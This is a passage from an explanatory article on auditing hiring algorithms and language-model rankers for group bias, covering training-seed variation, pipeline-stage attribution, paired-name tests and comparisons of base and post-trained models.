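Her examples include training length and privacy-protecting techniques, both of which can reduce accuracy for under-represented groups. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) discusses this argument and notes that stopping training early affects some parts of the data much more than others. Common patterns tend to be easier to learn, so a model stopped early may have learned little about rare ones.

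Part of the disagreement is about words. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, separates who is responsible for bias from where the bias is located. A trained model has no intentions and bears no blame, but the paper still concludes that bias can enter through algorithm design and model building as well as through data.

Experiments show that training alone can change the gap between groups. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks 50 times on the same data with the same loss, changing only the random choices made in training. Overall accuracy varied little, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely. The order of the records caused most of the variation in the gap, because predictions for under-represented groups were less stable.

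This result supports Hooker on the practical question, because an employer uses one trained model, and any extra error it makes about a group will affect every applicant it scores. The result does not show that training consistently favours one group, since the gap could move either way from run to run. Data still matter, because the instability was greatest for groups with few records.

### Retraining with only the loss changed

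To measure how much training contributes to bias, an auditor keeps the records, features, target and test applicants fixed, changes one training choice, and retrains the model. The auditor could switch from absolute to squared error, from ordinary to balanced weights, or from early to late fusion. Booth and colleagues suggest a similar series of small experiments to make bias measures easier to interpret.

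One run of each version is not enough, because the random seed can affect the gap between groups. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. They also varied how strongly the model compressed the audio. Across three seeds at three levels of compression, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For gender and age, compression explained more than the seed.

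Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem, because the error rate on familiar test data varied by only 0.04 percentage points across six seeds. Training on about twice as much data, which was also more varied, weakened the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

A rough formula gives the number of runs needed for each version:

runs ≈ 16 × (s / D)²

*s* is the standard deviation of the gap across seeds, and D is the smallest change worth detecting. This number of runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of D at the usual 5% significance level, and closely matches the numbers that Ginjala and colleagues recommend. If Cohen's *d* varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a change of 0.10 takes about four runs of each version, and detecting a change of 0.05 takes about 16. A few extra runs are sensible because the auditor has to estimate *s*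 from the same small number of runs.

For a model that is expensive to retrain, Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the gap between groups after each of many passes through the data in a single training run. In their experiments, the variation between passes was a good substitute for the variation between runs. They also found that choosing the order of the records in one pass could change the gap substantially with little effect on overall accuracy. A vendor could therefore present an unusually favourable version, so the auditor should fix the stopping point before seeing any results.

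The auditor also needs to hold other training choices constant. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared several such choices on seven datasets. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, caused the most variation in 23 of 35 comparisons of accuracy and fairness. Larger image models were not reliably fairer. If a vendor changes the loss and the optimiser together, the auditor cannot tell whether the loss caused any improvement.

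More training runs do not make up for a shortage of test applicants. In the video-screening audit by Subasi and Chudziak, 2 of 12 clips were wrongly flagged in one group and 4 of 46 in another. That gap of 8 percentage points could easily have been chance. The auditor should resample applicants to get a margin of error, and report it separately from the variation between seeds.

Group averages can also hide changes for individuals. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) retrained a small network with a new seed on four datasets, including income and employment data. Between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions changed. Two versions of a hiring model could therefore have the same impact ratio but still shortlist different people.

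If the gap stays about the same under several losses and weightings, the cause is probably in an earlier stage. If the gap changes by clearly more than it varies between random seeds, the training choice affects it. The auditor should begin with losses that contain no fairness term. A loss that directly penalises differences between groups will usually shrink the gap whether the fault was in the data, features, target or training, so a smaller gap does not identify the cause.

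## Separating the contributions of the stages

To work out how much each stage contributes to an unequal ranking, an auditor can map every stage from application to shortlist and measure the gap between groups after each one. The auditor can then change one stage at a time while keeping the rest fixed, before changing stages in combination.

Even people who know machine learning often guess badly about the cause of a model's bias. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu et al., 2023) describes a class of 37 graduate students who heard a lecture on how design choices cause harm, then had half an hour to explain a harm in a field of their choice. One team thought a child-welfare tool was unfair to Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, but that could not plausibly have caused the unfairness. Several other teams blamed "biased data" without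 saying what was wrong with it.

Trying every option is slow. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the American lender Upstart, in which a law firm tested many combinations of input features to find a less discriminatory model. The firm found one, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated its model by then.

### Mapping the steps

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, mapped a real recruitment process after interviewing two recruiters and a software developer. Their maps consist of sites (pieces of information such as a CV or a ranked list) and channels (operations that turn some sites into others). Each site comes from at most one channel and information never flows in a circle, so an auditor can trace any result back to everything that fed into it.

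The recruitment company's matching software extracts features from the CVs and the job description. It scores how well they match, once by similarity of meaning and once by fixed rules, and takes a weighted sum of the two scores. It then multiplies the sum by a factor that favours candidates living near the employer and sends the top candidates to a recruiter.

The recruiters did not know that the software ignored their job description whenever the client had supplied its own. An auditor who reworded the recruiters' descriptions to see whether the ranking changed would have found no effect, and might have wrongly concluded that wording doesn't matter.

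The researchers then checked whether possible sources of bias could affect the shortlist. They found that the location factor could, because where people live can correlate with their ethnicity or income. Employment gaps could not, because the software does not read dates. They also ruled out gendered language, provided that the software removes it. The removal may well fail, since classifiers could still tell men's CVs from women's after Leininger and colleagues had deleted names and neutralised job titles.

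A map can only show where bias could travel. To decide what to test first, an auditor could use a method from safety engineering, described in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026). Staff and fairness experts go through the process together and rate how likely each possible fault is and how much harm it would do. At a machinery company and a public university, they found possible faults in up to 27% of the elements of the recruitment process. The ratings are opinions, so they can't establish a cause.

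### Measuring the gap after each step

Where a step removes candidates, the auditor can compare the share of each group that gets through. The impact ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios for the steps. Suppose the software, a phone call and an interview each pass group B at 90% of group A's rate:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it.

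The ratio for a later step is hard to interpret because earlier steps change who reaches it. If the software holds group B to a higher standard, the members who get through will be stronger on average, so the interview could be biased against them even if its ratio is 1.0. To measure the interview separately, the employer would have to interview a random sample of applicants chosen before the software filters them.

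Fair steps can also combine into an unfair process. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. If the company hires two equally able people and puts one among strong colleagues and the other among weak ones, the second is much more likely to be promoted, even though hiring and promotion each follow a fair rule. Dwork and colleagues show that two steps are enough to produce any degree of unfairness, and that naive auditing can miss it.

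Within the ranking model, the auditor can compare how much each modality adds to the score gap. These contributions may cancel out, as *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) points out for models that classify medical images. For example, if the words put women 0.30 points ahead and the face features put them 0.25 points behind, the final gap is 0.05. Removing the face features without retraining the model would widen the gap to 0.30.

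### Changing one stage at a time

Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, measured the effect of individual preprocessing steps, such as filling in missing values or selecting features. They trained each model with and without the step, used both versions to classify the same people, and counted the decisions that changed. For each group, they calculated:

net change = (people who gained a favourable decision − people who lost one) / people in the group

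The step's effect is the net change in selection rate for the disadvantaged group minus the net change for the other group, which equals the gap in selection rates with the step minus the gap without it. The evaluation covered 69 steps in 37 models built for tasks such as predicting income or credit risk, with each comparison repeated ten times.

One of the credit models used two preprocessing steps. The first compressed the features, and the second selected those most useful for the prediction. With both steps, the model gave women a good credit rating 0.5 percentage points more often than men. Without them, women were 11.7 points behind. The selection step took a good rating away from 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women, so it was offsetting a bias from elsewhere. An auditor who removed it for treating men and women differently would have made the overall result less equal.

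Those lost ratings account for only 2.5 of the 12.2 points between the two versions. The effect of a step may depend on which other steps are present, although some of the discrepancy could be chance, because the test set had only about 300 people. Biswas and Rajan saw a clearer case in two other credit models, where the same scaling step had opposite effects on the fairness of a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

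Some of the findings apply to hiring records. Deleting rows with missing values introduced bias, while filling in the values was fairer. Resampling the data to balance favourable and unfavourable outcomes introduced the most bias of all the steps, even though people often use it to make models fairer.

Some steps, such as the one that turns categories into numbers, can't be removed. Biswas and Rajan replaced these with an alternative, so they measured each step's effect relative to that alternative. The target also has to be replaced rather than removed, because a model can't train without one. An auditor can say that training on recruiters' ratings produces a wider gap than training on work-test results, but not how much of the gap the target causes in general.

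An auditor can test a fusion method in the same way, as Swati and colleagues did when they compared early and late fusion on the same applicants and labels.

### Splitting a group's error into three parts

A model can be less accurate for one group because it has too few records, because it is too simple, or because its features say too little about that group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these causes by splitting each group's average error:

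error = noise + misfit + variance

The middle term is bias in the usual statistical sense, which has nothing to do with prejudice. The three terms add up exactly as shown for squared error, but other measures of error need extra weights.

| Part | What it measures | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | How much predictions change when the model trains on a different sample | More records from the group |
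| Misfit | How far the model's average prediction is from the best possible one | A more flexible model |
| Noise | The error that even the best possible prediction would make | New features that explain more about the group |

If the noise differs between groups, a model can equalize their errors only by getting more information or by being less accurate than it could be for at least one group.

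Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 Americans, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between the two miss rates by 40%, so variance had caused part of it. They estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

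To look for missing information, the researchers searched for groups with especially large gaps in error rates between women and men. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The features may predict managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories could help.

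An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled records. Misfit and noise are harder because nobody knows the best possible prediction, a problem that *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also describes. Comparing two models that use the same features avoids part of this difficulty, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out, leaving the differences in misfit and variance.

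The method assumes the labels are sound, and Chen and colleagues say correcting historical bias in them is outside the scope of their work. If the labels are biased, the suggested remedy can make things worse. Suppose recruiters take 10 points off everyone in group B, which makes up 10% of the records, and the features reveal nothing about group membership. The best prediction under squared error is then 1 point too low for everyone. Group A's ratings are 1 point higher than predicted and group B's are 9 points lower, which adds 1 to group A's squared error and 81 to group B's.

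The decomposition would classify this difference as noise, which implies that the remedy is new features. Any feature that identified group B would close the gap in errors, because the model could then apply the full 10-point penalty to the group's members.

### Why shares of blame may not add up

An employer may want to know what percentage of the gap comes from the labels and what percentage from the features. The answer can depend on which one the auditor repairs first. In FairCVtest, where the researchers planted a penalty against women in the labels, Peña and colleagues reported these gender impact ratios:

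| | Original features | Features with gender information reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised labels | 0.372 | 0.894 |
| Corrected labels | 0.927 | Not tested |

Correcting the labels alone raises the ratio by 0.555, and cleaning the features alone raises it by 0.522. These gains add up to 1.077, but raising the ratio from 0.372 to 1 (equality) takes only 0.628. The gains overlap because the model learns to penalize women only if the labels contain a penalty and the features indicate who is a woman. Either repair removes most of the disparity, so adding the other raises the ratio only a little more.

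The overlap is even clearer in the 2020 version, where Peña and colleagues also tried gender as a direct input. Correcting the labels raised the number of women in the top 100 from 13 to about 50, and so did removing the gender input. Either change alone closed nearly the whole gap, so the gap can't be divided between the two stages.

Shapley averaging is a way to divide the credit anyway. It comes from game theory, where it splits a joint gain among the players who produced it. The auditor works out how much each repair adds in every possible order and takes the average. With *v* as the impact ratio after both repairs, the shares are:

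labels = ½ × [(0.927 − 0.372) + (*v* − 0.894)]

features = ½ × [(0.894 − 0.372) + (*v* − 0.927)]

Both formulas contain *v*, the result that Peña and colleagues never measured. If *v* were 0.90, the labels' share would be 0.28 and the features' share 0.25. If *v* were 1, the shares would be 0.33 and 0.30. The difference between the shares is 0.033 for any *v*. It corresponds to nine women on a shortlist of 1,000 and could easily be due to chance.

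The same combination is missing from the later experiment with language models, in which Peña and colleagues tested corrected labels and masked words separately but did not report a model with both.

Even with the missing result, Shapley shares would be a poor guide to what to repair. An employer who read that the features caused 47% of the gap might expect cleaning them to remove about half of it, but in FairCVtest cleaning them removed most of the gap. Cleaning the features also leaves the wrong labels in place, where they could affect the next model, and the shares don't show this.

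Testing one repair at a time can also miss a fault entirely. Suppose the photo and the biography each reveal gender well enough for the model to reproduce a penalty. Removing the photo might raise the impact ratio only from 0.40 to 0.42, and removing the biography might raise it to 0.43, but removing both could raise it to 0.90. The auditor can measure how far two repairs depend on each other:

interaction = ratio with both repairs − ratio with the first only − ratio with the second only + ratio with neither

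In this invented example the interaction is +0.45, so the repairs achieve much more together than separately. In FairCVtest it would be about −0.5 if *v* were close to 0.93, because the repairs overlap.

Repairs to four stages can be combined in 16 ways, so training each version four times to allow for random variation would take 64 runs. The auditor can use fewer runs by testing each repair alone, all of them together, and any pairs that may interact according to the map. If repairing everything closes the gap but no single repair does, the auditor can look for the combination responsible. Black and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to interactions between stages, so few published results show which pairs matter most.

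Shapley averaging can also divide up the contribution within a stage. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) splits a difference between groups among individual features, using a two-step version first developed to analyse income inequality. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022) calculates a value for each training record, which could help an auditor find the records that make a model unfair. Exact values would usually take far too long to calculate, so the method replaces the real model with a simpler nearest-neighbour approximation.

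### Why a gap may be visible only in the early stages

An auditor usually has less evidence about decisions than about the steps before them. Subasi and Chudziak demonstrated this in November 2026 by testing the TikTok video-screening model at three stages. Of their 790 test clips, 482 were in Vietnamese, 234 were in English and 74 had no detected language. The study compared languages rather than ethnicities, and the task was content moderation, so the results illustrate a method for auditing hiring models but don't show what such an audit would find.

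| Stage | Finding | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on text length | The median Vietnamese clip keeps 57.4% of its text and the median English clip 76.2% | 0.042 |
| Text features | A probe identifies the language group far better than chance | 0.02 or less |
| Video features | A probe does no better than chance | 0.33 |
| Decision | The model wrongly flags 16.7% of safe clips with no detected language and 8.7% of safe English clips | 0.59 |

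The 7.97-point gap in wrongly flagged clips was measured on only 58 safe clips, 12 of which had no detected language. In a simulation, the chance of detecting a gap of this size was about 11%. The chance would have reached 80% only if the model had wrongly flagged about 45 to 50% of the safe clips with no detected language. A non-significant result from such a small sample is therefore almost no evidence that the decisions were fair.

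The model reads only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's speech and on-screen text. Subasi and Chudziak attribute the greater loss of Vietnamese text to Vietnamese needing 6.9% more word pieces per character than English, but that difference is too small to be the main cause. The medians imply that a typical Vietnamese clip has roughly a third more word pieces than a typical English one (about 111 versus 84), probably mostly because it contains more text. The researchers found no significant difference in the amount of text, but that does not mean the amounts were equal.

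It is also unclear whether the lost text affected any decisions, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with a higher limit. The tests don't follow a single gap through the model. The text-length test compares Vietnamese with English, while the largest gap in wrongly flagged clips is between English and clips with no detected language. The probe's success is unsurprising, since the text features come from words in different languages.

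Hiring audits face the same shortage of evidence. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply, and the employer shortlists 50. An auditor who compares all 1,000 scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between the groups' means, which would produce an impact ratio of about 0.63 if the scores are normally distributed. If the auditor compares only selection rates, the ratio has to fall to about 0.26 for the same chance of detection. At that ratio, the employer shortlists about three people from group B instead of the ten expected under equal rates.

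Auditors should report how many people each test included and the smallest gap it could have detected. If an early stage has a clear gap and the shortlist doesn't, they should repair the early stage and rescore the same applicants. Comparing each person's scores before and after the repair removes much of the variation between people, so it can detect a smaller effect than comparing two groups on a shortlist.

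### What each test needs and what it can miss

Outside auditors often have access only to scores and shortlists, which rules out most of these tests.

| Stage | Test | Access needed | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Compare past records with current applicants, and retrain with reweighted hires | Training code and records, including those of rejected applicants | Past recruiters may have acted on information nobody recorded |
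| Features that reveal group membership | Run a probe, then swap that modality's features between applicants | Features before fusion, applicants' groups and a working copy of the model | Another modality may supply the same information |
| Features that leave out or mismeasure something | Rescore applicants using human transcripts, and compare reliability between groups | Recordings and a working copy of the model | The missing context may be something nobody collected |
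| Target | Retrain on a different target, and compare scores with a blind-marked work test | Training code and an independent measure of performance | Both measures may share the same bias |
| Loss | Retrain with other losses and weights, using several random seeds | Training code and data | The fault may lie in an earlier stage and affect every version |
| Combinations of stages | Repair two or more stages together | Training code and a usable repair for each stage | Untested combinations may behave differently |
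| Shortlist | Calculate the impact ratio at the employer's cut-off | Scores and applicants' groups | The shortlist may be too short to reveal a gap, or opposing faults may cancel out |

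## Auditing language and vision models used as rankers

An employer can also rank applicants without training a model. One way is to send each CV and the job description to a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Gemini, and ask for a score. Another is to compute embeddings of both documents, *u* and *v*, and rank applicants by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

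similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Vision-language models also accept images, so an employer can submit a CV with its photo as a single page.

In all these cases the developer has already chosen the data, the target and the loss. The employer controls only how software parses the CVs, which CVs a search step retrieves, the wording of the prompt and the length of the shortlist.

### The four stages in a ready-made model

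Developers usually train a language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then often from judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training).

| Stage | Nearest counterpart | Who controls it |
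|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Pretraining, where the model learns which names, words and faces go with which jobs | Developer |
| Features | Input processing: parsing, summarising and retrieving CVs, and converting text and photos into embeddings | Employer and developer |
| Target | Example answers and preference training, which define a good answer | Developer |
| Loss | The developer's training objectives and, at the point of use, the prompt | Developer and employer |

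The last two rows match only loosely. Nobody trained the model to reproduce this employer's hiring outcomes, so an auditor has no hiring target to compare the scores with. The prompt partly substitutes for that target by describing a suitable applicant. It can also act partly like a loss function, for example when an instruction to accept only the top 10% leads the model to reject borderline applicants.

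Most tests that involve retraining are therefore out of the employer's reach. It can still change the input and compare the outputs.

### Running a paired-input test

A paired-input test compares two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, so a consistent difference in the results must come from that sign.

Names are the easiest sign to change, but they convey more than race or sex. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it tested favoured popular names and names associated with older people, as well as female and stereotypically White names. An auditor should use many names per group and check whether a few of them produce the result. Photos need the same care, because two faces may differ in hairstyle or glasses as well as in sex. Changing the languages and hobbies a candidate lists tests for bias that remains after an employer removes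 names, but some of them may be relevant to the job.

The order in which two CVs are presented can affect which one a model chooses. Suppose a model always picks the first of two equal CVs, and group A comes first in 70% of pairs. The model then chooses group B 30% of the time and group A 70%, a ratio of 0.43, although group membership had no effect on the choice. Presenting every pair in both orders removes this distortion. If the CVs differ, the auditor should also swap the names, as *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) did with 22 models.

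The test also needs some clearly stronger and weaker CVs, because a model that cannot tell applicants apart will look fair. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that appeared unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Pairs with two names from the same group are also useful because they show how much results vary for reasons unrelated to group.

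For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with different results contribute to the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets a callback, *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and *n* the number of pairs:

gap = (b − c) / n

McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The standard error of the gap is roughly √(b + c) / n. If 30 of 500 pairs have different results, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so an audit of that size could easily miss a gap of 2 points.

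For numerical scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the sizes of the differences within pairs. Pairs built on the same job posting tend to give similar results, so the auditor should resample whole postings to get a margin of error.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this test to fourteen language models. They built 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 entry-level American job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. A further test of thirteen models used 48,048 pairs, each with one man and one woman.

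These are eight of the fourteen models. Gaps are in percentage points, and the callback rates and pair counts come from the race test.

| Model | Released | Callback rate | White minus Black | Pairs with different results | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 1,396 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | 2,282 | −5.80 |
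| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 908 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 3,643 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (not significant) | 895 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (not significant) | 2,803 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | 1,775 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 1,406 | −0.67 |

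GPT-3.5-turbo gave a callback to only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named applicant in 443 (χ² ≈ 186). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven significantly favoured Black names even after a correction for testing 14 models. In the other test, 10 of the 12 later models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations, but the earlier generation consists of one model. The later results are solid evidence that the later models did not favour White names in this test. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training pushed models past neutral and later back towards it, but they did not test this. They also report that the race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models, which would suggest a common cause. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.31 with GPT-3.5-turbo included and −0.07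 without it, so the later models show no such pattern.

Percentage-point gaps can mislead when callback rates differ this much between models. GPT-3.5-turbo gave callbacks to about 92% of White-named and 90% of Black-named applicants, an impact ratio of 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku gave them to about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule.

A model's decisions can also be unstable when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b had no significant race gap, but in roughly three-fifths of the pairs where anyone got a callback, only one of the two otherwise identical applicants did. Pairs with two White or two Black names would have shown whether particular names caused this or whether the model was inconsistent. The model's callback rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, a difference the paper does not explain.

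The margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because Gao and colleagues resampled postings but not names, and the names came from short published lists. The models also saw only the employer, job title, location and date of each posting, which is much less than an employer would normally supply.

### Cultural signs in anonymised CVs

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested CVs without names. They had a language model write 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, in versions meant to suggest men or women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). Five versions of each CV for each of the eight groups produced 4,000 more CVs.

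Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity from these additions with a macro-F1 of 0.97. Almost all of the information came from the languages: the score stayed near 0.97 with languages alone and fell to 0.13 without any additions. Gender depended on several weaker signs. The score for gender rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, 0.86 when they added volunteering and 0.98 when they added hobbies. Obvious signs can make every model look equally good at identifying these traits. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 CVs and found meaningful differences between them only when the signs were faint.

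Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each expanded CV with the original, showing each pair in both orders. In a separate test, the models scored each CV from 1 to 100. In the comparisons, the win rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men most often ranked first in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring.

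Some gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups would appear by chance, so the fairly consistent order of the groups across models is better evidence than the gap. But every model saw the same CVs, and some of the details added to them could matter to an employer. Membership in a robotics club, for example, might suggest that a candidate has technical interests, as well as that he is male. In a cleaner test, the researchers changed only the languages, for jobs that required no particular language. The Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested.

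Asking for a short explanation before the decision raised the average gap in win rates from 6.5 to 7.2 points. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, and the average increase was not statistically significant. An employer therefore can't count on explanations to reduce bias, but the evidence that they increase it is weak.

### Why audits disagree

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very small race and gender effects in three current models. The researchers checked that the models responded to real differences in quality, then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit, but the effects stayed small. The models favoured applicants who appeared more experienced, though most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the CVs.

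This result can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' findings. Eleven of their 13 later models had race gaps of about one point or less. Four of those gaps were not significant even with 24,024 pairs, and a much smaller audit could easily miss the other seven.

The format of the test explains some of the other disagreements. Across 41,717 comparisons, *Beyond the Name* found that forcing models to choose between two CVs could produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 from format and position effects rather than genuine bias. Results may also depend on the kind of decision. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) found that most models chose women slightly more often than men for favourable outcomes such as promotions, but chose both at nearly equal rates for unfavourable ones such as layoffs.

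The wording of the job posting can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied* (2026), six models gave women an average of 6.72 out of 10 when the posting used "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, and 7.53 when it used communal language. Men's scores were unaffected. An audit that uses only one style of posting could miss this effect.

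More realistic prompts can reveal larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the best candidates to the prompts. Differences in interview rates between groups reached 12%, and instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, stopped working.

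Results for embedding models vary just as much. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) used more than 500 real CVs and 500 job descriptions, and found that the models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and female names in only 11.1%. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 base candidates for five jobs, and found mostly acceptable results for an embedding model fine-tuned to match candidates with jobs. Most of the researchers on that study work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. One of their measures gave a borderline warning even for the neutral CVs, so a warning on that measure does not necessarily indicate bias.

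These studies used different models, names and measures, so they cannot show how much the format, prompt and posting each affect the results. An auditor can measure this for one system by keeping the CVs fixed and changing one of the three at a time.

### Photos and interview recordings

Few published audits give a vision-language model an applicant's photo. In the main example, Yu and colleagues had four such models score images of made-up CVs from 0 to 100, with and without a computer-generated headshot. The table shows two models' gender gaps in points, after allowing for race and age. Positive numbers mean men scored higher.

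| Occupation | InternVL2-8B, no photo | InternVL2-8B, photo | GPT-4o, no photo | GPT-4o, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | −0.02 | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Construction labourers | +0.07 | +7.16 | −0.48 | +0.60 |
| Schoolteachers | −0.07 | +0.12 | −0.73 | −1.16 |
| Registered nurses | −0.17 | −0.57 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Software developers | −0.17 | +0.33 | −0.36 | −0.19 |

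The 7.16-point gap is by far the largest, and it appeared in only one model and one occupation. The qualifications were the same with and without photos, so the photos must have caused the change. Sex may not be the only reason, because the generated faces could also differ in ways the researchers did not control.

Yu and colleagues also divided each gap into an effect through qualifications, an effect through names and addresses, and a remaining direct effect. The direct effect grew noticeably with photos in 8 of 20 comparisons. They also found a direct effect in 49 of 80 tests without photos, even though the true direct effect should be zero there, because those CVs contained no sign of sex outside the name, address and qualifications. The effect of sex is probably difficult to separate from that of the name, because men with typically female names are rare and the analysis grouped names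 into broad categories. The total gaps are therefore more reliable than this breakdown.

*Edu-MMBias* (2026) has vision-language models choose between photos of two students with equivalent written qualifications, and lets the models decline to choose. The study is about education, but an employer could use the same design for hiring.

There is even less evidence on interview recordings. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and found that models rated women and people of colour above White men. However, transcripts leave out the face and voice. The video benchmark VMDT comes closer to testing recordings, but it measures models against online workers' ratings, so it can miss any bias the workers share. To test recordings properly, an auditor could have the model score the same answer with different faces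 or voices, as in the test for human raters.

### Comparing base and post-trained models

A paired-input test shows that a sign affects the result, but not which training phase is responsible. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigated the training phase using ten models whose developers publish both the base and the post-trained version. Each model chose between two applicants for a vacancy in 760 cases across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age, and ran each version of a case 20 times, switching the order of the applicants for half the runs.

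Post-training reduced older applicants' chances relative to younger ones by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with eight of the ten models shifting in that direction. It also shifted preference towards Black names by an average of 1.5 points, but nearly all of that came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had favoured White names by about 7 points. Five other base models already slightly favoured Black names. These results only partly support Gao and colleagues' hypothesis, because post-training removed a preference for White names in two models but had no consistent effect on racial preference in the rest.

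Bone and colleagues could also compare versions of one model, Olmo, saved during post-training. The age gap was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.3 at the end of post-training. The gap therefore grew during fine-tuning, which also made the model much better at matching applicants' skills to the job. The comparison does not identify which training examples were responsible, and the other nine models may differ.

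Base models are an awkward baseline for such comparisons because they haven't been trained to answer questions. In Granite's base version, how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy had almost no effect on the choice. The model had to return one of two names, so its apparent preference for White applicants may partly reflect which names were more common in its training data. The age result has a different weakness, which is that a graduation year also suggests how much experience an applicant has and how recent their education is.

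Bone and colleagues then counted applicants whom at least nine of the ten models chose less than half the time. Their share rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training, when it was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones. Only the difference between age groups is evidence of bias, because much of the overall rise reflects better agreement about skills. Someone has to lose each comparison, so ten models that agreed perfectly would exclude about half of all applicants.

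Models from different developers may share training data and methods, so an employer that changes vendors may keep the same bias. For the same reason, a similar gap in two models is not independent evidence that the gap reflects real differences between applicants.

### Swapping the parts an employer controls

An employer can test its own part of the pipeline by changing one component at a time. Replacing only the embedding model that retrieves CVs shows which model produces the smaller gap, but not whether the difference comes from training data or training method.

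Bias can also enter when a model summarises applicants. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues examined summarising and ranking separately and found meaningful differences in the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) also studies summaries, using 320 first names to see how a name alone affects the summary's description of an applicant.

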